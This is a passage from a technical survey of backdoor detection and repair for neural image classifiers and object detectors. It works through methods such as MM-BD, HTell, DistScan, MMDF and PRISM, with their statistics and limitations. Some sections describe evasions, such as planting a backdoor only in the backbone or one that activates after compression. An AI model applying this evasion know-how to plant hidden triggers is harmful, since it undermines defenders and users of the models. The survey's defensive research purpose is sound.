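MM-BD did far worse in a later test by a different group. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran it on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean networks in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, using the official code and adjusting the threshold for each combination of dataset and architecture. It flagged 35.1% of the backdoored networks and 19.4% of the clean ones.

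A wider range of architectures and attacks explains only part of this gap. For patch triggers on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the architecture that Wang and colleagues used, MM-BD detected 25% of the backdoors in the new test. Poisoning rates don't explain the gap either. Yu and colleagues poisoned up to 10% of the training images, compared with about 1% in the original patch attacks, and by the overfitting argument, more poison should make the backdoor easier to find. But in their ResNet-18 networks, detections fell from 5 of 16 at a poisoning rate of 1% to 1 of 16 at 10%. The two groups used different training algorithms, which might affect how strongly a network overfits, but neither group has tested this. Each group was also evaluating its own method, so a replication by a third group would be useful.

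Suppose one downloaded classifier in ten has a backdoor. With the original error rates at the 5% level, an alarm raises the probability of a backdoor from 10% to 47%, and a pass lowers it to about 1%. With the rates from the later test, an alarm raises it to only 17%, and a pass lowers it to only 8%. A defender who can't tell which rates apply should therefore keep checking images from every class, even after a classifier passes.

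### When every class is a target

MM-BD computes its p-value on the assumption that at most one class is a target. In an all-to-all attack every class is a target, so the backdoor can enlarge all K margins. The curve is then fitted to target classes, and there is no reason to expect r_max to stand out from it.

Comparing a classifier's margins with those of clean classifiers can still help a defender detect a backdoor. Wang and colleagues trained ten CIFAR-10 classifiers with all-to-all attacks, using a separate patch for each pair of classes, and compared their maximum margins with those of ten clean classifiers. They measured the separation by the area under the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate, counting only false alarm rates below 25%. The area was 0.247 out of a possible 0.25, so a fixed cut-off would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. But a defender needs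 clean classifiers for the same task, or similar knowledge, to choose that cut-off.

### Removing natural features from the search

A clean class with strong natural features can have a maximum margin close to the target's, which hides the backdoor. In December 2025, Yang and colleagues proposed a change to the search called class subspace orthogonalization. It assumes that the target class's large margin comes from both its natural features and the trigger, while other classes have only natural features. Suppose the target reaches a margin of 22, of which 14 comes from the trigger, and a clean class reaches 20. These margins are hard to tell apart, but if the search could exclude natural features, they would be 14 and 0.

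This can work exactly in a linear model. Some training methods, such as support vector machines, build the weights of a clean class as a sum of its own training images, each multiplied by a number that is zero or positive. Yang and colleagues search only inputs of length 1 that are orthogonal to all of these images, meaning that multiplying the input by each image pixel by pixel and adding the products gives zero. The logit of a clean class is then zero for all of these inputs. The target's weights also include triggered images from another class. The restriction does not remove the part of those images that no combination of the target's clean images can reproduce, so the target's logit can still be positive.

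Real networks need an approximation, for which the defender uses ten clean images per class. For each class c, the method first learns a mask, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that marks which internal features the network needs to recognise the class. It chooses the mask so that the marked features are enough for correct classification and the remaining ones are not. It then searches for the image z that maximises

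margin_c(z) − λ·C_c(z),

where C_c(z) is the average cosine similarity between the features of z and the masked features of the clean images, with negative similarities counted as zero. Yang and colleagues set λ to 400, so a similarity of 0.1 costs as much as 40 units of margin. The detector records the margin it reaches, without the penalty, and tests it against the other classes as before.

Yang and colleagues tested this on the attacks described earlier, which used as little poison as possible. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 attacks with a single source class.

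| Trigger | Detected by MM-BD (%) | Detected with the added penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 66 | 96 |
| Single pixel | 68 | 100 |
| Blended | 52 | 84 |
| Chessboard | 32 | 78 |
| Input-specific | 10 | 48 |
| Reduced colours | 0 | 36 |
| Warp | 0 | 20 |
| None (false alarms) | 14 | 4 |

The penalty improved detection of every trigger. It also raised detection of the patch from 40% to 70% when the attacker put the trigger on correctly labelled images from other classes. It reduced false alarms from 24% to 14% on GTSRB and from 22% to 12% on a 40-class part of TinyImageNet. These false alarm rates are rough estimates because there were only ten clean networks for each dataset.

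The method should struggle when a trigger produces features similar to those of the target class, because the penalty then suppresses the trigger too. The low figures for input-specific and colour-reducing triggers fit this expectation, but the warp was even harder to find, and its features resemble the target's much less. Another test also suggests that similarity is not the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues built a trigger from pieces of a dog's face, with "dog" as the target class, and detected at least 90% of the backdoors at every strength they tried, though these were all-to-one attacks, which are generally easier to detect.

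### Probing the last layer directly

In May 2026, Yu and colleagues introduced HTell, a method that requires no search. It treats the classifier as a backbone that turns an image into a list of features and a head that turns those features into logits. They argue that a backdoor tends to enlarge the region of feature space that the head assigns to the target class, so random features should fall there unusually often.

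The test first passes 32 images of random noise through the backbone to find the approximate range of its features. It then feeds random lists of features into the head. It draws each value uniformly between 0 and 1 for most networks whose features are never negative, and from a bell curve centred on zero for the others. It averages the resulting softmax probabilities for each class and raises an alarm if the highest average exceeds a threshold. In one experiment with ten classes, the threshold was 0.179, compared with the 0.1 that each class would have received from an even split.

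HTell detected 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 2.11% of 426 clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per network. But Yu and colleagues used 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks to choose its settings and thresholds for the different architectures. A defender who downloads a single classifier for an unusual task is unlikely to have such networks, and MM-BD doesn't need them.

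An attacker can also easily keep the backdoor out of the head. When the attacker trained a clean network, froze its head and planted the backdoor only in the backbone, detection fell to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on GTSRB, while clean accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point. Moving the probes to an earlier layer raised detection to about 90%.

In all-to-all attacks, no single class necessarily stands out, so Yu and colleagues compare a network's full list of class averages with the average list from clean networks. This version detected 693 of 700 backdoored networks and raised 8 false alarms in 210 tests of clean ones. It detects backdoors but doesn't identify the target classes.

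A related method, DFBScanner, examines only the weights and biases of the final layer, without running the network. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it detected 97.17% of backdoors with a false alarm rate of 0.95%, in about a millisecond per network. DFBScanner combines several measures because backdoors change the final layer in different ways. In one ResNet-18 with a blended trigger, for example, the target class's weights were not clearly larger than those of other classes, but its bias was the largest.

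### Checking object detectors

An object detector finds and labels every object in an image, so it has no single margin per image. It first produces many candidate boxes, each with a class and a confidence, and then removes duplicates. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) introduced DistScan, a test that uses the class labels of these candidates. In a clean detector, the labels occur in roughly the same proportions as in the training data. Planting a backdoor shifts these proportions, even on images without a trigger.

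DistScan runs the detector on a few hundred clean images, discards candidates with a confidence below 0.0005 and counts the rest by class. If P is the resulting list of proportions, Q is the list for the training data and M is their average, it calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS(P, Q) = ½·KL(P, M) + ½·KL(Q, M),

where KL(P, M) is the sum over classes of P_c·log(P_c / M_c). The divergence is zero when the proportions match, and DistScan raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. The defender doesn't need the network's weights but does need to know how often each class occurred in the training data.

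On 288 object detectors, with triggers that affected the whole scene, the average accuracy was 96.99%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is optimistic, because the researchers chose each threshold to maximise accuracy on the same networks they were testing. The probability that a backdoored network scores higher than a clean one doesn't depend on the threshold. It was between 0.91 and 1.00 in these tests, and averaged 0.87 over 18 further combinations of attack and architecture.

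The result can also depend heavily on the confidence cut-off. With Faster R-CNN trained on the 80 classes of the COCO dataset, for example, raising the cut-off from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered accuracy from 95% to 68%.

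## Flagging an image by how far its margin falls when activations are bounded

Clean images vary so much in their margins that a cut-off on the raw margin misses many triggers. The Maximum-Margin Defense Framework (MMDF) avoids much of this variation by comparing each image's margin in the original network with its margin in a copy whose activations are bounded. The defender chooses bounds that barely affect clean images but weaken the network's response to a trigger, so a large fall in the margin suggests that a trigger is present. The method requires access to the network's internal layers and a set of clean images, but no knowledge of the trigger or the target class.

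### Capping the activations

Each unit in a network outputs a number called its activation, which has no upper limit under ReLU. Activation bounding gives each unit a cap z and replaces its activation h with min(h, z), without changing the weights. In a convolutional layer, all the units that apply the same filter to different parts of the image share one cap.

Suppose a unit never exceeds 4 on clean images but reaches 30 when the trigger is present, and its weight into the target class's logit is 0.5. With the trigger present, the unit adds 15 to that logit. Capping the unit at 4 reduces this contribution to 2 and changes nothing on clean images.

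Deleting the unit would also block the trigger, but the network may need it for clean images. A repair method called Fine-Pruning deletes units that clean images rarely activate. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a patch attack still succeeded 86% of the time after Fine-Pruning. They attribute such failures to units that respond strongly to both clean images and triggers. A cap can limit these units without removing them.

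Wang and colleagues introduced activation bounding in the same paper as MM-BD, as a repair method called MM-BM. MM-BM finds the smallest activation caps that keep accuracy on the clean set at 95% or more. With 20 clean images per class, it reduced the success rate of a noise patch on CIFAR-10 from 99.9% to 1.8% when every class except the target was a source. But the chessboard trigger still succeeded 99.5% of the time, and 53% of the time even with 500 clean images per class.

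The chessboard gets past the caps because it raises many activations slightly. If it raises 100 units from 2.0 to 2.3, and each has a weight of 0.5, the target's logit rises by 15, as much as in the example above, yet no unit comes near a cap of 4. Caps low enough to stop this would also cut off activations needed to classify clean images.

### Choosing caps that limit the margins

MM-BM penalises large caps, although the sign of a backdoor is a large margin. In 2023, Wang and colleagues proposed MMAC (Maximum-Margin Activation Clipping), which penalises large margins directly. Let g_c(x) be the logit of class c in the original network and g_c(x; Z) the same logit with the set of caps Z. MMAC chooses Z to minimise

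L(Z) = average of [g_c(x; Z) − g_c(x)]² + λ · average of M_cj.

The squared differences cover every class and every clean image that the original network classifies correctly. They are zero if the caps leave the logits of these images unchanged. This part of the objective assumes that a backdoor has little effect on the logits of clean images, so those logits are a reliable reference even in a backdoored network. Logits also give more information than labels. If the caps reduce a clean image's margin from 9 to 1, its label stays the same, but the squared differences grow.

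M_cj is the largest margin that the jth search finds for class c in the bounded network. The searches work as in MM-BD. For CIFAR-10, MMAC runs 50 searches per class, because overfitting can create large margins in several places. MMAC averages over all classes, so the defender doesn't have to identify a target class.

The number λ balances the two aims. Very high caps preserve the clean logits but leave the backdoor intact, while caps near zero remove the large margins but make the network useless. The caps and the large-margin images depend on each other, so MMAC updates them in turn.

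1. Set every cap to 1 and λ to a small value such as 0.1.
2. Keep the caps fixed and search for 50 large-margin images per class.
3. Keep those images fixed and adjust the caps by a small step that lowers L(Z).
4. Check the bounded network's accuracy on the clean set. If it is at least 95%, multiply λ by a fixed factor to put more weight on limiting margins. Otherwise, divide λ by that factor.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, returning to step 2 at regular intervals because changing the caps can move the largest margins elsewhere.

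In *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*, the procedure stops when L(Z) changes by less than 0.0001 between rounds, or after 300 rounds.

The repeated searches make MMAC slow. It takes about 274 seconds to process one ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, compared with about 25 seconds for MM-BM. The defender does this once per network, then runs each incoming image through both the original and the bounded network.

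The gradient approximation from the overfitting argument helps explain why the caps weaken a trigger. For a small additive trigger v, source class s and target class t, the target's lead over the source on the triggered image is approximately

(lead on the clean image) + v·∇(g_t − g_s).

Suppose the target's logit is 5 below the "stop" logit on a clean stop sign, and the trigger adds 14, so the target leads by 9. The squared differences in L(Z) keep the clean gap of 5 roughly constant when activations are bounded. But once a unit reaches its cap, small increases in its input no longer affect its output, so the trigger may add less. If it adds 3, the bounded network correctly classifies the image as "stop". If it adds 6.3, the target still leads, but by 1.3 instead of 9. The caps are not guaranteed to reduce the trigger's effect by any particular amount.

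### Measuring the fall in the margin

When the target still wins in the bounded network, a comparison of the two networks' labels finds nothing wrong. MMDF can detect such an image because it compares margins. If c* is the class that the original network predicts for image x, the statistic is

S(x) = margin of c* in the original network − margin of c* in the bounded network.

Both margins are for the class that the unbounded network predicts. Suppose that network predicts "speed limit" by a margin of 9, and the bounded network predicts "stop" by a margin of 2 over "speed limit". The margin of "speed limit" has then fallen from 9 to −2, so S = 11. Subtracting the margins of each network's own prediction would give only 7.

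To set the threshold, the defender computes S for each image in the clean set and fits a Gaussian to the results. With the p-value cut-off of 0.005, MMDF flags an image if its S exceeds the mean by more than 2.576 standard deviations.

Suppose that the falls on clean images have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The threshold is 0.4 + 2.576 × 0.5 = 1.69. A stop sign with a sticker then arrives and produces these invented logits:

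| Network | Speed limit | Stop | Yield | Margin of "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Bounded | 6.0 | 4.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The margin falls by 7.7, far above the threshold, so MMDF flags the image even though both networks classify it as "speed limit". A clean image whose margin falls from 14.0 to 13.4 is not flagged, although its raw margin is much larger.

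The defender can then reject the image or relabel it with the bounded network's highest-scoring class other than c*. In the example, that class is "stop", and the defender has to exclude c* because the bounded network still scores "speed limit" highest. Excluding c* also means that if MMDF flags a clean image that the original network classified correctly, the new label is always wrong. Rejection is therefore safer where a person can review the image.

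MMDF can miss a triggered image whose margin is small before the activations are bounded. If bounding lowers the margin of "speed limit" from 0.8 to −0.5, the bounded network predicts "stop", but the fall of 1.3 is below the threshold, so the defender keeps the original prediction, "speed limit".

*Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* describes a version of MMDF that closes this gap by also flagging every image on which the two networks disagree, but the published results seem to come from the margin test alone. In one set of all-to-all attacks with a chessboard trigger, the attack succeeded on 2.4% of triggered images with the bounded network and on 10.0% with MMDF. The success rate could hardly have risen this much if MMDF had flagged every disagreement, because it would then have replaced the attacker's label whenever the bounded network gave a different one.

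### Results on CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues tested MMDF on the six all-to-one attacks described at the start, giving the defender 50 clean images per class. The table gives average percentages. "True class restored" is the share of triggered images that MMDF assigned to their true class.

| Trigger | Attack success with MM-BM | Attack success with MMAC | Attack success with MMDF | True class restored by MMDF | Clean accuracy with MMDF |
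|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 86.0 | 89.4 |
| Blended | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 86.9 | 90.0 |
| Chessboard | 81.8 | 26.2 | 0.5 | 67.4 | 89.1 |
| Warp | 9.9 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 85.0 | 87.0 |
| Input-specific | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 80.8 | 89.2 |
| Clean-label | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 86.8 | 86.8 |

We can also estimate MMDF's miss rate from the attack success rates. MMDF never returns the class it has flagged, so when an attack still succeeds, MMDF has nearly always failed to flag the triggered image. For the input-specific trigger, 94.3% of triggered images reached the target class without a defence and 3.4% did so with MMDF. It therefore missed about 3.6% of the images on which the attack would have worked.

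The benefit of the margin test is clearest for the chessboard trigger. With MMAC alone, the attack success rate averaged 26% with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points, so the caps must have worked well in some networks and poorly in others. MMDF reduced the success rate to 0.5%, because the target's margin usually fell sharply even when the capped network still chose the target class. But MMDF restored the true class for only 67% of these images and gave almost a third of them a label that was neither the attacker's nor the right one.

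Despite these low miss rates, clean and triggered images had overlapping falls in margin for every trigger except the two visible patches, so the balance between missed triggers and false rejections depends heavily on the threshold.

The caps can also be adapted to networks that don't use ReLU. Some activation functions let large negative signals through, so the defender sets a lower bound as well as an upper one. In one such network with a patch backdoor, MMDF reduced the attack success rate from almost 100% to 0.01%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.1%.

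### Other datasets and other kinds of attack

Wang and colleagues also trained five networks for each of several attacks on three other datasets, and gave the defender only five clean images per class. They left out the warp, input-specific and clean-label attacks, which are hard to make work on these datasets. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, with standard deviations for MMDF.

| Dataset | Trigger | No defence | MMAC | MMDF |
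|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Patch | 100.00 | 3.97 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Chessboard | 97.16 | 26.60 | 6.85 ± 7.95 |
| TinyImageNet | Patch | 96.95 | 1.71 | 0 |
| GTSRB | Patch | 100.00 | 0.11 | 0 |
| GTSRB | Blended | 99.27 | 0.47 | 0.87 ± 1.59 |
| GTSRB | Chessboard | 99.90 | 19.12 | 17.95 ± 31.03 |

For the chessboard on GTSRB, the standard deviation is much larger than the mean. Since a success rate can't be negative, the five networks must have differed widely. Four networks at about 2% and one at about 80% would give almost exactly these figures. An owner with only one network would not know whether MMDF protected it. The margin test also hardly improved on the caps alone, whereas on CIFAR-10 it removed nearly all the remaining chessboard successes.

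MMDF can also be used against attacks with several target classes, an advantage over MM-BD, because it tests whichever class the network predicts for the image. With MMDF in place on CIFAR-10, all-to-all attacks succeeded on 0.9% of triggered images with a patch, 2.5% with a blended pattern and 10.0% with a chessboard. For attacks with one source class and one target class, the rates were 0.4%, 9.2% and 4.6%, in the same order. The blended result again varied widely between networks, with a standard deviation of 10.6 points.

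### How many clean images MMDF flags

The nominal false rejection rate is 0.5%. Wang and colleagues don't give the actual rate alongside their accuracy results, but the loss of clean accuracy sets a minimum for it.

Let A be the accuracy of the original network on clean images, A′ the accuracy with MMDF, and r the share of clean images that MMDF flags.

1. An unflagged image keeps its original label, so MMDF can't turn a right answer into a wrong one without flagging the image.
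2. The share of images that go from right to wrong is therefore at most r.
3. The loss A − A′ equals the share that go from right to wrong, minus the share that go from wrong to right.
4. The share in line 3 that go from wrong to right can't be negative, so A − A′ ≤ r.

The accuracy of networks without a backdoor gives these minimums:

| Dataset | Original accuracy (%) | Accuracy with MMDF (%) | Minimum share of clean images flagged (%) |
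|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.41 | 88.99 | 2.42 |
| GTSRB | 94.86 | 90.39 | 4.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.49 | 66.31 | 1.18 |
| TinyImageNet | 57.92 | 56.89 | 1.03 |

On average, MMDF flagged at least 2.42% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 4.47% of clean GTSRB images, nearly five and nine times the nominal rate of 0.5%. The GTSRB figure is less certain because accuracy with MMDF varied between networks by a standard deviation of two percentage points. The same calculation for the six kinds of backdoored CIFAR-10 network gives minimums from 1.4% for the input-specific trigger to 3.9% for the warp.

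The actual false rejection rates are probably higher. The original network had already misclassified some of the flagged images, and relabelling corrects a few of them, which offsets part of the accuracy loss. Suppose MMDF flags 4% of clean images, and the original network classified three-quarters of those correctly. Relabelling then turns 3% of all clean images from right to wrong. If it also corrects 0.58%, accuracy falls by 2.42 points, the same as the loss on CIFAR-10, even though the false rejection rate is 4%.

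Flagging every disagreement between the networks would raise the false-positive rate further. On unattacked CIFAR-10 networks, MMAC alone reduced accuracy to 87.47%. The original and bounded networks must therefore disagree on at least 3.9% of clean images, and this version of MMDF would flag all of those images.

The small clean set can't explain the whole excess on CIFAR-10. If the falls in margin followed a bell curve, the defender would have to underestimate their standard deviation by about 23% to flag 2.4% of clean images instead of 0.5%, but the typical sampling error with 500 clean images is only about 3%. The true distribution may have a longer tail than a bell curve.

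Another likely cause is that MMDF sets the threshold from the falls in margin of the same clean images that MMAC used to choose the caps. Because MMAC chose the caps to preserve the logits of those images, the margins of new clean images will tend to fall further, which makes the threshold too low. A defender with enough clean images can avoid the problem by choosing the caps with one part of the set and fitting the null distribution to the rest.

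MMDF missed few triggered images on CIFAR-10, but it also rejected several times as many clean images as intended. Flagging only the intended 0.5% of clean images would require a higher threshold, which would miss more triggered images, particularly those whose margins fall by amounts also seen in clean images.

### Later work on caps and margins

MMDF first appeared as a preprint in August 2023, and Wang and colleagues presented it at an IEEE workshop on machine learning for signal processing in September 2024. All six triggers in the main test date from 2021 or earlier, so its scores may not hold against newer attacks. The group that designed the detector also ran the tests, including one against an attacker who trains a network to keep its activations below the caps.

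Later researchers have used the caps more than the margin test. *PAD-FT* (2024) selects training images that appear clean and uses them to choose the caps, so it needs no separate clean set. This requires access to the training data, so it doesn't help an owner who has downloaded only the finished network. The earlier MM-BM came second in the first IEEE Trojan Removal Competition, according to Wang and colleagues. Neither result measures how well a fall in the margin identifies triggered images.

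Some recent repair methods use margins without capping activations. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, CVPR 2026) introduces LMR, a method that retrains the network. LMR picks one suspected target class and widens the margin against it on clean images of other classes, whereas MMAC reduces the largest margins that any class can reach.

1. Train a copy of the network to give wrong answers on a few clean images until its accuracy is close to guessing. This suppresses ordinary features but should leave the backdoor largely intact. The class with the highest average log-probability is the suspected target, c.
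2. Retrain the network on clean images from the other classes, with a penalty of max(0, z_c − z_b + 3) for each image, where z_c is the logit of class c and z_b is the highest logit among the other classes. The penalty disappears once class c trails by at least 3.
3. During the same retraining, apply a smaller penalty if an image's true class doesn't lead every other class by at least 0.5. This protects accuracy on the classes that are not under suspicion.
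4. Find the inputs to the final layer whose weights for class c changed most during retraining, and disconnect them. Then train briefly on clean images from all classes to recover the accuracy lost on class c.

A short derivation in the supplement to *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* explains the penalty. Adding a trigger changes the features that enter the final layer by some amount v, and this raises the margin of class c by at most

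‖w_c − w_b‖·‖v‖,

where w_c and w_b are the final-layer weights of the suspected class and of its strongest rival on the clean image. If the margin of class c on a clean image is −3 and the trigger can add at most 2.5, then the margin on the triggered image is at most −0.5, and the attack fails.

The defender can't check this condition, because v depends on the unknown trigger. The value of 3 comes from experiments, and it can't fully explain the method's success. In the backdoored CIFAR-10 network that the supplement examines, class c typically already trailed by 6 to 8 on clean images, and the trigger still overcame the gap. Retraining must therefore also have weakened the trigger, and its effect on the margin did fall almost to zero in the supplement's measurements.

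In tests on CIFAR-10, LMR reduced the average success rate of nine attacks from 96.8% to 0.5%, while average clean accuracy fell from 95.6% to 95.0%. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, it reduced the average success rate of seven attacks from 94.2% to 0.7%. A run with 500 clean images took 22 seconds. Yang, Xu and colleagues compared LMR with eight other defences but not with MMAC or MMDF. Their networks and attack settings also differed from those of the 2023 tests, so the scores don't show which approach is better.

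LMR also worked on backdoors that stay inactive until the owner compresses the network, either by storing its weights at lower precision or by removing some of its filters. In one ResNet-18, a backdoor succeeded on 0.4% of triggered images in the full network but on almost all of them after the owner removed half the filters. Applying LMR first kept the success rate after compression at 1.5%. However, it also reduced the full network's clean accuracy from 90.9% to 84.7%.

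With backdoors of this kind, the trigger has almost no effect in the full network, so MMDF's caps have no enlarged margin to reduce. A defender who plans to compress a network should therefore choose the caps and set the threshold on the compressed version.

LMR produces a repaired network that classifies every image without indicating whether the image contains a trigger. LMR also suppresses only one class, so it is not designed for all-to-all attacks. MMDF instead keeps the original network in use and flags individual images.

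## Checking the prediction against the margin of a separate model

MMDF compares a suspect network with a capped copy of itself, so both models contain the backdoor. A defender can instead check the network's prediction against a separate model that the attacker has not touched. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, preprint first released in January 2026) introduced one such method, PRISM.

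For each image, PRISM takes the label that the suspect classifier predicts and calculates that label's margin in a second model. A trigger can make the suspect classifier label a frog as an airplane, but it should not raise the airplane score of a model without the backdoor. A small margin is therefore the warning sign, the opposite of the signal in MM-BD. The check uses only the suspect classifier's label, so the owner doesn't need a clean set or access to the classifier's weights. PRISM does need the class names and a stream of incoming images.

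### How CLIP scores a label

The second model is normally CLIP, a vision-language model. One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another part turns text into an embedding of the same length. OpenAI trained the original version on 400 million captioned images, moving each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Cosine similarity measures how well two embeddings match, and equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

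To use CLIP as a classifier, the defender writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a frog". The embedding of this sentence is the class's text anchor, and CLIP assigns an image to the class whose anchor is most similar to the image's embedding. This requires no training on the task, but accuracy varies widely between datasets. Xu and colleagues measured 86.7% on CIFAR-10, 25.1% on GTSRB and 13.4% on SVHN, a set of house-number digits in ten classes.

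PRISM adapts CLIP to the task with a visual prototype for each class, the average embedding of the images it has already accepted with that label. The score of class c is then

s_c = ½·(similarity to the prototype of c) + ½·(similarity to the text anchor of c).

The prototypes make the second model partly dependent on the suspect classifier, because accepted images keep the classifier's label and that label determines which prototype each image updates. On SVHN, where the text anchors are hardly better than guessing, most of the useful information presumably comes from the prototypes.

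### The exponentiated margin and its threshold

Let ŷ be the suspect classifier's label. PRISM calculates

Δ = exp(s_ŷ − the largest s_c among the other classes).

Δ is above 1 if the second model also gives ŷ the highest score, and at most 1 otherwise. The exponential stops a few extreme disagreements from distorting the averages. For example, margins of −3 and −8 become 0.05 and 0.0003, both close to zero.

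For each class k, PRISM keeps a running mean μ_k, standard deviation σ_k and skewness γ_k of Δ. Skewness measures asymmetry as the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by σ_k³. It is zero for a bell curve and positive for a distribution with a longer upper tail.

For a bell curve, a natural threshold would be two standard deviations below the mean. PRISM adjusts this with the Cornish–Fisher expansion, a formula that approximates the quantiles of a skewed distribution. With a base coefficient ζ, the adjusted coefficient and the threshold are

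ζ′_k = ζ + (γ_k/6)·(ζ² − 1) and τ_k = μ_k + ζ′_k·σ_k.

The default is ζ = −2, so ζ′_k = −2 + γ_k/2. A skewness of 1 changes the coefficient from −2 to −1.5, and a skewness of −1 changes it to −2.5. PRISM accepts the suspect classifier's label if Δ > τ_k. Otherwise it returns the class with the highest score in the second model.

Suppose a triggered picture of a frog arrives and the suspect classifier labels it "airplane". The second model gives these invented scores, scaled up from cosine similarities:

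| Class | Text anchor | Prototype | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Bird | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Airplane | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The margin of "airplane" is 0.9 − 3.1 = −2.2, so Δ = exp(−2.2) = 0.11. If the running statistics for "airplane" are a mean of 6, a standard deviation of 3 and a skewness of 1, the threshold is 6 − 1.5 × 3 = 1.5. PRISM rejects "airplane" and returns "frog".

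Without the skewness correction, the threshold in this example would be 6 − 2 × 3 = 0. Since Δ is always positive, PRISM would accept every image, including the frog. If clean values of Δ follow a Gamma distribution with the same mean, standard deviation and skewness, the corrected threshold rejects 1.9% of them.

### Two mistakes in the explanation of the threshold

Xu and colleagues justify the coefficient of −2 by pointing out that about 95% of a normal distribution lies within two standard deviations of the mean. But PRISM rejects images only at the lower end, so it would reject 2.3% of a normal distribution, not 5%. An appendix gives a closer figure of 2.5%.

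The main text also says that positive skewness raises the threshold "to reduce false rejections", but under PRISM's acceptance rule, a higher threshold rejects more images, both clean and triggered. In the example, a clean photograph of an airplane with Δ = 1.2 passes a threshold of 0 but not one of 1.5. The formula still moves the threshold in the right direction, because a positively skewed distribution has a short lower tail and the uncorrected threshold rejects fewer images than intended. The appendix correctly describes the reverse case, in which negative skewness lowers the threshold and keeps valid clean images from being rejected.

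The correction can also become too large. When the skewness exceeds 4, ζ′_k is positive and the threshold is above the mean. PRISM limits the estimated skewness to between −10 and 10, but at 10 the threshold is three standard deviations above the mean. By Cantelli's inequality, a threshold that high rejects at least 90% of images from any distribution with that mean and standard deviation. Capping the skewness at 2 would keep ζ′_k at −1 or below.

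### Updating from accepted images only

PRISM stores a count and the running sums of Δ, Δ² and Δ³, which are enough to calculate the mean, standard deviation and skewness without storing any images. Skewness estimates from a few values are unreliable, so PRISM phases in the correction over roughly the first 100 images. If the 100 images are counted across all classes, each of the 43 classes in GTSRB gets only two or three on average, and the early thresholds are rough.

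After this warm-up, only accepted images update the statistics and prototypes, so rejected images with triggers do not lower the mean or widen the spread. An attacker may still try to distort the estimates by submitting many triggered images.

Leaving out rejected images also has a drawback. PRISM discards the lowest clean values along with the triggers, so the remaining values have a higher mean and a smaller spread, which makes the next threshold stricter. The size of this effect is easy to calculate for a standard normal distribution, though Xu and colleagues do not report such a calculation. The calculation below omits the skewness correction.

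1. A threshold of −2 rejects 2.3% of clean images.
2. The accepted values have a mean of 0.055 and a standard deviation of 0.942.
3. The next threshold is 0.055 − 2 × 0.942 = −1.83, which rejects 3.4% of clean images.

Cutting off the lower tail also makes the accepted values positively skewed, so the skewness correction raises the threshold further. Repeating the calculation until the threshold stops changing gives these results:

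| Stage | Threshold without skewness correction | Clean images rejected (%) | Threshold with skewness correction | Clean images rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −2.00 | 2.3 | −2.00 | 2.3 |
| After one round | −1.83 | 3.4 | −1.72 | 4.2 |
| Final value | −1.73 | 4.2 | −1.32 | 9.3 |

In the table, each round's statistics come only from images accepted under the previous threshold. PRISM gives equal weight to all accepted images, old and new, so its threshold would rise more slowly. Real values of Δ also don't follow a normal distribution, so the table shows the direction of the bias better than its size.

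### Results on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB

Xu and colleagues tested PRISM on 11 attacks and compared it with eight other defences that need no labelled clean images. On CIFAR-10, PRISM reduced the average attack success rate from 96.4% to 0.8% and raised clean accuracy from 92.0% to 93.2%. Each table entry gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate, averaged over the 11 attacks.

| Defence | How it works | CIFAR-10 (%) | GTSRB (%) |
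|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 92.0 / 96.4 | 98.0 / 79.0 |
| CLP | removes sensitive units | 90.1 / 34.6 | 93.5 / 26.3 |
| LPP | refined version of CLP | 89.3 / 28.8 | 95.7 / 20.4 |
| C&C | compresses the network | 87.7 / 55.3 | 81.8 / 28.2 |
| ScaleUp | scales pixel values and compares predictions | 83.7 / 37.5 | 97.3 / 46.8 |
| TeCo | corrupts the image and compares predictions | 86.3 / 29.5 | 95.2 / 47.8 |
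| BDMAE | masks and restores parts of the image | 90.2 / 42.8 | 96.8 / 35.8 |
| ZIP | rebuilds the image with a generative model | 82.4 / 40.6 | 96.2 / 25.2 |
| Refine | learns changes to the input that neutralise triggers | 86.9 / 14.3 | 97.7 / 11.0 |
| CLIP alone | ignores the suspect classifier | 86.7 / 0.4 | 25.1 / 0.1 |
| Ensemble | averages the logits of both models | 94.7 / 75.7 | 91.2 / 28.8 |
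| PRISM | checks the label's margin in CLIP | 93.2 / 0.8 | 93.4 / 3.6 |

The CIFAR-10 results may come from a small sample. Every attack success rate for PRISM in this comparison is a multiple of 1.1%, which suggests about 90 triggered images per attack. If so, eight of the 990 triggered images succeeded across all the attacks. An attack with a true success rate of 3.3% would still have no successes in 90 images about one time in twenty.

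On GTSRB, PRISM has the lowest average attack success rate of any defence that keeps the classifier usable, but only because Refine failed against both clean-image attacks, in which the attacker changes only training labels. On the other nine of the 11 attacks, Refine averaged an attack success rate of 0.3% and a clean accuracy of 98.1%, compared with 3.1% and 93.7% for PRISM.

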